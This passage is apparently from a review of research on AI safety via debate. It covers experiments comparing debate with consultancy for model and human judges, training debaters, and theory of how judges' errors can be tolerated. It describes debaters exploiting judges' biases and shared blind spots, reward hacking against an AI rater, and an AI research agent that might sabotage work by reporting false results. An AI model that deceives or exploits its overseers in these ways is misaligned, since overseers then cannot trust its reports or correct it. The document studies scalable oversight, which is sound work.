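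Kenton and colleagues turned existing question sets into choices between a correct and a wrong answer. On three tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing relevant information, as in the earlier experiments with hidden stories. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable than they were. This is closer to the problem debate is meant to solve.

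Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and four models of different strength judged them. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. It compared less favorably with having the judge answer the question without hearing any arguments or reading the article.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
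|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The table leaves out the questions about images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. Debate made no significant difference on those questions. On the tasks with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

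Irving and Askell's threshold idea predicts that debate helps strong judges and harms weak ones. The results with nothing hidden fit this only in part, because debate harmed both the weakest judge and the strongest. Kenton and colleagues discount the strongest judge because it had no disadvantage for debate to overcome, and they think Gemma, the weakest, couldn't learn much from the arguments. They rely mainly on the two middle judges and conclude that debate offered a small benefit or none. They also suspect that training had prepared the models to answer questions directly but not to weigh debates, so practice might improve their judging.

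Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. The gain was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study, and it was hard to see when nothing was hidden from the judge. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

### The dispute over baselines

These results would support opposite conclusions about debate, depending on the baseline. Comparing debate with the judge answering directly tests whether debate gives the judge anything beyond their own ability. But consultancy is closer to the situation of a judge supervising a stronger system, who usually has to assess an answer the system has already given.

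Another reason consultancy can make debate look good is that model judges tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Before training, Arnesen and colleagues' judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time. The consultant was right in only half the sessions, so at least 22% of the verdicts must have been wrong. They trained the judge on human verdicts to try to correct this.

They then added two baselines with a pair of consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story.

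| What the judge read | Judge accuracy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 9 points |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% | 5 points |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% | 2 points |
| Debate | 77% | |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Replies to the opponent can explain at most two of the nine points, and those may instead reflect differences in how the researchers trained the debaters and the consultants. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, which allow no replies. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either their debaters did not refute each other properly or the judge gained nothing from the refutations.

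This fits the suggestion that the New York judges did better in debate mainly because each side quoted what the other left out, although Arnesen and colleagues tested only a model judge and fairly weak debaters.

Other researchers object to making a consultant defend an assigned answer. In "open consultancy", the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge that always agreed with it would have been right that often, compared with 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy.

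Against this baseline, debate lost its advantage in overall accuracy, even when one debater could also choose its answer. Judges were more accurate with the consultant on the hidden-article tasks and at least as accurate on most of the others. However, they usually accepted the consultant's answer when it was wrong, and they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice after a debate. Which method is better depends on whether researchers care more about average accuracy or about catching the stronger model's mistakes. Undetected mistakes are especially harmful in training because the system learns to repeat them.

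In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) designed both formats so that no model was forced to lie. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

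| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

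Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the criticism instead.

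Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Their paper *When does debate help a weak judge*, which they rewrote in June 2026 to include mathematics, describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability, which sounds like Irving and Askell's threshold. But the paper also reports that a judge's habit of checking predicts the results better than its general ability does.

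Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later replies added nothing measurable. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems. Arnesen and colleagues' two consultants had defended opposite answers, but Elasky and colleagues did not require their second consultant to challenge the first.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the two sides should be opponents. They used expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, at least one of them correct, and hid nothing from the judge. After ordinary debates, in which neither model could change its answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, no better than choosing at random. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement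 and could adopt each other's answer. The collaborative method depends on both models trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues accept that a dishonest model would threaten it as much as it would threaten debate, so their result does not address the danger that consultancy was designed to test.

### Training debaters against a model judge

In most of these comparisons, researchers instructed finished models to debate. The 2018 proposal, however, was to train models through debate, and Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make the judge more accurate. Their debaters started as copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. During training, their success rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more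 accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with a different model as judge (correlation 0.98), which was much less true of the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the debaters had learned more than how to please one judge. Arnesen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement carried over to human judges.

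In 2026 researchers also began to measure whether debate makes the trained system's own answers more accurate. Kenton also led the paper behind the Google DeepMind post. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a person, rates the answers. Reward hacking means getting high ratings by exploiting the rater's errors.

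With only the judge's ratings, the system's accuracy peaked at 72.6%. Adding a critic that trained alongside it raised the peak to 74.7%, and training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on ratings alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider stability more important than this small gain. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge's ratings kept rising. Developers who lack an answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so they need a method whose accuracy does not fall as training continues.

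Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the system's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They would even accept a critic that lies, as long as the first answers become more accurate and better aligned with what people want. Success by this measure does not show that the judge can tell which side is honest.

Some debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of criticisms to prevent critics from taking over the debate, and they think judge hacking probably happens by default without such restrictions. They contrast their result with another team's experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the answers became more accurate even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

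It is unclear how much the critic needs to train. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made answers more accurate, but selecting stronger criticisms brought no significant further gain. This weakens the case for having both sides improve by competing, a central idea of the 2018 proposal. However, the main test used only 28 questions, so small gains would have been hard to detect. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using a critic that did not train was no better than using none.

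It is also unclear whether further rounds help. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the system answer the critic helped with a much weaker judge but not with their standard judge.

All of these experiments involve a limited gap in ability between judge and debaters. Engels and colleagues studied wider gaps in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen model grew stronger. Debate may therefore be the best of these methods and still become unreliable when the gap is large.

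### What model judges can show about people

Results with model judges are most relevant to human judges where both make the same mistakes. A preference for longer arguments is one likely example. Parrish and colleagues found it in human judges in 2022, and Kenton and colleagues' model judge showed it in 2026.

Human and model judges may also share a tendency to trust an adviser too much. Ought's human judges tended to believe what they read, and Shi and colleagues found that people with AI help did worse on the questions the AI got wrong. The models that summarised a critic instead of checking its claims may have failed in a similar way. If so, experimenters should measure how often human judges check a debater's claims, as well as how often they reach the right answer.

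Other errors probably come from how developers build and train models. In the 2024 study, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability suggested, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering often made them less accurate, possibly because weaker judges then ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Neither result is good evidence of how people would behave.

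Model judges may also avoid mistakes that people would make. The judge in the 2026 mathematics experiment could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and it had learned from data similar to the debaters'. A layperson judging two physicists is much further behind the debaters and may not understand the question. Kenton and colleagues warn that the gap between people and superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports that people and models respond differently to debate.

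Experiments with model judges are therefore more useful for choosing which debate formats to test on people than for predicting how accurately people will judge. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating their work with human judges. Tasks that hide no information from the judge would be especially informative, because debaters cannot help merely by quoting a text the judge can't see.

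## Judges with mistaken beliefs and panels of judges, 2025 to 2026

Most experiments with human judges used questions about stories the judges had never read, so the judges had no opinions to overcome. On real questions about science, medicine or politics, people often have a view before they hear any arguments. Irving and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2018. Two later experiments recorded what people believed before and after an AI debate.

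### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, or that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. They chose 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

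They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks do not work.

Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then heard three rounds of argument from either two debaters or one consultant, could ask questions, and judged the claim again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. The judges could not open these pages, so they had to rely on the arguments alone. There were 448 sessions in each format.

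| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |

Accuracy rose by about 7 points with debate among both mainstream judges and sceptics, although Rahman and colleagues say that debate helped mainstream judges most. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate but made sceptics more accurate. This difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

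The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Judges' general opinions about the pandemic were evidently a poor predictor of their accuracy on particular claims, so comparing the two groups is a weak test of how debate works on people with mistaken beliefs.

When judges began with a wrong answer, debate was less likely to correct them the more confident they were. It corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence.

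When a consultant argued against the judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong. Debate led fewer judges to abandon a correct answer. Among judges who were highly confident and right, 13.1% changed to the wrong answer after debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After hearing from one consultant, judges would have scored better by always saying 50%, which gives a score of 0.25.

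The comparison between the two formats has a serious weakness, because the debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected. Every judge did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Debate's 10-point lead matches what the New York team and Khan and colleagues found, but some of it may come from these differences between the judges.

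### Ten little-known technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided this problem by having each participant judge only once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an extended version of a paper accepted for the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference, reports results from 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and mirror-image versions of biological molecules.

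Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used this choice to divide them into two groups of roughly equal size, one with correct general beliefs and one with incorrect ones. Participants then chose between two narrower statements. In this example, the correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the incorrect one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

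After giving their confidence, participants read a debate about the narrower statements and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each debater had to argue in line with the general belief that matched its position. The honest debater could therefore cite Concorde's passenger service. The dishonest one had to insist that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, and it told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

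This rule stopped the debaters from drifting towards the same position, but it also forced the dishonest one to defend a sweeping falsehood. A smaller falsehood might have been more convincing, and a debater trained to win would choose for itself which one to defend.

The debaters' only advantage was that they knew more than the judges; they had no hidden text to quote from. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

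The numbers of people in this table follow from the paper's percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Most of it came from people with wrong general beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right after a debate. Accuracy among people with right general beliefs rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

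Consultancy raised confidence the most but did not make people more accurate. After debate, people who were more confident were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. People who were less confident at the start seemed to gain slightly more from debate, but the difference was not significant.

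### How strong is the evidence for debate?

The 92 judges' final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%. This includes 50%, so they may have ended up no better than guessing. The significant result is the change from their starting accuracy of 41.3%, which was unusually low compared with the 50% to 52% at which people began in each of the other four conditions.

In two further conditions in the same paper, participants also read a debate alone and answered again before discussing it with others. With them included, the accuracy of all 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (interval about 53% to 64%). This is better evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but the gain is 10 points instead of 16.

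The paper emphasises that accuracy improved significantly with debate but not with consultancy. These results do not show that debate is better than consultancy, because each test was only for a change in accuracy within one group. If one method raised accuracy by 10 points and another by 8, each with a margin of error of 9, only the first gain would be significant, but the methods could be equally good.

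In the experiment, the rough interval for the change is +7 to +26 points with debate and −17 to +12 points with consultancy. The intervals overlap, and the true effect of consultancy could be a gain of several points.

The difference between the groups is less certain. Debate judges' final accuracy was 8.9 points higher, with an interval from about −6 to +24, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Comparing how much each group's accuracy changed gives debate a 19-point lead, with an interval of about 2 to 36, but this comparison favours debate because its judges started 10 points lower and had more mistakes to correct. When all 324 debate readers are included, both intervals include zero. An experiment would need about 500 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points.

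In their direct test with individual human judges, Carro and colleagues compared ordinary debate with a version in which 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic, to test whether what they had learned carried over. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% in ordinary debate (p ≈ 1.0). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit therefore transfers to related questions. But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, and 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing, so the transfer remains unproven.

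There is firmer evidence for a more specific advantage, that debate protects correct answers better than consultancy does. Among people who began with the right answer, 16% of all the debate readers gave it up, compared with 44% of the consultancy judges. Among those who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 35% and consultancy 41%, so despite the paper's title, debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found much the same pattern, which makes it less likely to be a chance result. A likely reason is that in consultancy, nobody rebuts a dishonest consultant who argues against a judge's correct answer.

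Neither experiment shows how much of the improvement people could have made alone, because nobody was asked to think about the question for longer and answer again without help. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate judges only read a finished exchange, while consultancy judges could ask questions.

The experiments also did not test the most worrying case, in which a debater learns to exploit a judge's beliefs. The debaters had not been trained to win and did not know what their human judges believed. Rahman and colleagues did tell debaters about the beliefs and backgrounds of some model judges, and this did not make those judges less accurate. That is limited reassurance, because training could teach debaters to exploit such information more effectively than instructions alone do.

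### Human and model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight language models. The table shows the models' accuracy when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant rise) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant rise) |
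| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant fall) |

Humans gained the most from debate, but all the models except Gemma still finished with higher accuracy than the humans. The models had probably learned many of the answers in training, which left the best of them little room to improve. The results therefore show that people, who knew less at the start, learned more from the arguments, not that they are better judges.

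Much of the small models' decline came from a preference for whichever argument appeared first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater went first and 42.4% when the dishonest debater did. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. A debater could exploit this bias without making a better argument, but developers can detect it by showing the judge each debate in both orders.

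To study mistaken beliefs in models, Carro and colleagues had to assign the beliefs, usually by telling the model what to believe. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when its assigned belief was right and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when its assigned belief was wrong. The instructions told models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions, so the results are poor evidence about human stubbornness.

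Other comparisons between people and models give different results. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were more accurate than model judges in every format. The questions were about a story the judges could not see, so a model's general knowledge was little help. On the COVID-19 claims, people reached 70.1% accuracy after debate, GPT-4o 69.8% and Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%. Which kind of judge does better seems to depend heavily on whether the models already know the answers, although the three studies also used different models and recruited people differently.

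Rahman and colleagues then told GPT-4o to imitate their human judges, giving it each person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, higher than the human judges' accuracy, but it gave the same verdict as the person it was imitating only 66% of the time. Two judges with these accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the imitations could not reliably predict what each person would decide.

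### What a majority vote can do

If one judge is not accurate enough, several might be. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* pointed to Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains when a majority vote helps. Suppose three judges decide independently, and each has a probability p of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its accuracy is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven such judges, the majority is right about 71% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

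The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If each misleading argument fools either all three judges or none of them, the vote is no more accurate than one judge. Voting can also fail to help when some questions are harder than others. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so that their average is still 60%. A vote of three raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easier half and lowers it to 21.6% on the harder half. Overall accuracy is 59.4%, slightly worse than a single judge's.

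Debate makes judges likely to make the same mistakes, because they may all read the same persuasive lie. If they also share a false belief, adding more judges only makes the wrong verdict more likely. Jury theorists therefore recommend choosing judges who tend to make different mistakes.

### Voting and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate alone. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study.

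The result is close to what Condorcet's formula predicts. The 324 people who read these debates were right 58.6% of the time, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. Shared mistakes did not appear to cancel out the benefit of voting, although 72 groups are too few to rule out a modest effect from them. The interval for weighted voting is about 54% to 75%, and weighted voting was right in only two more groups than a simple majority. The groups also reuse verdicts from people in the other conditions, so they are not separate evidence that debate works.

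The theorem's caveat also applies here. After the debate, weighted voting was right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had the right general belief, but only 44.4% of the time in groups where most had the wrong one. A supervisor who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether most of a group's members have the right belief.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy over voting alone. In one condition, people read a debate, answered, and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes in an online chat room, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. The discussion raised average confidence from 66% to 71%.

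In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers, without knowing that they were models. Participants' accuracy was 50.5% at the start, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, and neither change was significant. These discussions were short and unstructured or strictly limited in length, so the results do not rule out a benefit from more organised methods, such as having judges review each other's reasoning.

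### Conformity among models

The same paper studied panels of three or seven models, each with an assigned belief. Most panels contained copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three copies, models in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

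Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases. This could account for much of the drop.

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive than right ones in these panels. In panels of three, minority models with the right belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. If this pattern were general, it would count against the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference was not significant in the tests the paper reports, and it may have arisen only because the models followed one assigned belief more closely than the other.

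Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but made no significant difference in panels of seven copies of the same model. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different invented background, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped. Increasing panel size from three to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy with any method.

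The panels of copies are an extreme example of shared mistakes, because the researchers gave most members the same belief. Human groups are more varied, but people who get their information from the same sources can also share false beliefs. Results from the mixed panels suggest that adding judges who reason differently helps more than adding more of the same kind.

### Which of the 2019 questions have some data

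Four of the seven questions in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* now have some data from human judges. Untrained people recruited online were right 58.6% of the time after debates about unfamiliar technologies. Agreement with other judges and high confidence after a debate have both worked as signs of accuracy, which could help identify good judges without an answer key. Researchers have also compared debate formats several times and have some results on groups, where voting looks more promising than discussion.

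There is much less evidence on whether training helps. Judges in some experiments improved a little with feedback, but that is not a comparison between trained and untrained people. It is also unclear which kinds of question people judge best. Judges did better on questions about hidden stories than on COVID-19 claims or unfamiliar technologies, but those experiments also differed in many other ways.

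Nobody has yet shown whether a person who judges well in one subject also judges well in another. Carro and colleagues tested whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question, not whether judging skill does. Testing skill would require the same people to judge debates in several subjects. Rahman and colleagues' judges saw many claims, all about COVID-19.

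## How proposals now state what they need from the judge, 2023 to 2026

The 2018 complexity argument modeled the judge as a fast algorithm that never made mistakes. Since 2023, theorists have included human judgment as a separate part of their models so they can state exactly what a debate needs from people. Most of these models still assume that people's answers are correct, but a few allow some to be wrong.

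### Human judgment as the definition of correct

The change began with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), in which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate. They start from a task that people could judge if they had unlimited patience. A long procedure works through the task step by step. Wherever it needs a human opinion, it consults an oracle, a black box that stands for a person and answers one question at a time.

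Suppose assessing a research report properly would take 10,000 small human judgments. One debater, Alice, writes out every step with the answer she says a person would give. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person makes only that one judgment. If Alice's answers match what people would say, Bob has no wrong step to point to.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under suitable assumptions, the number of questions a person must answer stays constant however long the procedure is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the debaters need only feasible computation and the judge needs much less. The 2018 theory required the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

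The main limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in ordinary language, in enough detail that careful people could check all of it. This leaves out the expert hunches that worried Barnes and Christiano, because nobody can spell them out for a layperson.

The theorem guarantees that the debate gives the same answer as the long procedure would have, but not that this answer is true. Such analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If people would wrongly accept one of Alice's 10,000 steps, that step counts as correct and Bob gains nothing by attacking it. Psychologists would have to find out how often this happens. Complexity theory, not an experiment with judges, motivated the model.

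Later theory has mostly kept this kind of judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must read to decide it correctly. This number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a question that a circuit of a million logic gates could answer, the judge must read a little over 20 bits.

The result doesn't model judge error, so it includes no remedy for it. Because the judge reads so little, each mistake also matters more. A person with a 1% chance of misreading each of 20 bits would misread at least one in about 18% of debates. Rereading the bits would catch slips of attention but wouldn't correct a misunderstanding.

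*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that must prove its claims, but keeps the oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) also keeps the oracle, which gives each question one fixed answer, yes or no.

### "Good human input" as a premise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, made the requirement explicit in May 2025 in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims.

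1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors from it.

The judge matters most for the second claim. According to the safety case's summary, debate can reward the right behaviour only if it has a guarantee that training has explored enough alternative strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and "good human input". Continued training during use is then meant to keep the agent honest, but only where no single mistake is disastrous.

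The sketch leaves open how to design protocols that avoid systematic human error. Geoffrey Irving, who leads much of this work at AISI, addresses that problem in a companion post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He calls the long procedure M and the human judge H. The premise is then that M(H), the procedure with real people answering its questions, is safe. M also covers decisions such as when to consult a person, whether to hear counterarguments and how to train the judges.

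Irving wants an assumption about people to be "sensible a priori, verifiable via experiment" and useful for proving theorems. "Good human input" does not yet meet that standard because it does not specify a quantity that an experimenter could measure.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* repeats Irving and Askell's 2019 idea that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability. But a judge well above that level could still have a few predictable blind spots, and training would push debaters to find them.

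### Random and systematic errors

Suppose judges give the wrong answer to 10% of narrow claims. These errors could be random, so that any judge has a 10% chance of misjudging any claim, or systematic, so that every judge is wrong about the same 10% of claims. The table shows how often the verdict is wrong in each case.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, claim chosen at random | 10% | 10% |
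| Majority of five judges, claim chosen at random | 0.9% | 10% |
| Majority of five judges, claim chosen by a liar who knows their weaknesses | 0.9% | 100% |

The first row is the same for both, so a test of average accuracy could not distinguish them. Voting removes most random errors but does not remove errors that all five judges share.

A dishonest debater does not need to know the judges' weaknesses in advance. Suppose it can defend a false conclusion in ten ways, each ending in a different false claim, and each claim independently has a 10% chance of being one that judges get wrong. The chance that at least one defence works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Self-play training would find a defence that works and lead the debater to use it again.

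Real judges probably make both shared and random errors. If they all get the same 2% of claims wrong and each makes random errors on another 8%, a majority of five is wrong about 2.5% of the time. Adding more judges can't bring this below 2%.

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions* (June 2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, addresses the danger of judge hacking in debates that split a question into smaller ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, cites the judge hacking paper for both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries.

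### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 post proposes a protocol that tolerates some systematic errors. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule that picks out questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever one of those questions reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If Alice relies on a mistake that judges always make, Bob can correct it.

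Bob can also misuse this power against an honest Alice, so she needs an argument that survives it. Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's conclusion needs 20 answers in a row to be right, he can win by changing one. If it needs most of 25 studies to support it, and all 25 do, she still has a majority of 15 after he changes ten.

Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He thinks something similar may hold for debaters with limited computing power, but is not confident. As in prover-estimator debate, the drawback is that some correct but fragile arguments lose.

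#### Which questions count

The guarantee's meaning depends on whether μ describes the questions people normally answer or the questions they receive once debaters have learned to play well. Irving warns that these may be very different. People might answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, but trained debaters might send them mostly questions from the other 1%.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a similar effect in safety research written by AI, in which optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

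Developers can observe the second distribution by recording the questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that judges are right about nearly all of them.

Wei Dai, a reader, also objected that almost all possible questions are irrelevant to any one dispute. If Bob may overrule 1% of everything people could be asked, that 1% might include every question about icebergs, and an honest Alice could then never win a debate about them. Defining μ separately for each subject would reduce the problem, but researchers would then need an error rate for each one.

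Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore borrows the saved copies used in cross-examination:

1. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once he has seen the question.
2. It tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he does not overrule too many answers.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Before each of the judge's answers takes effect, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether Bob may replace it.

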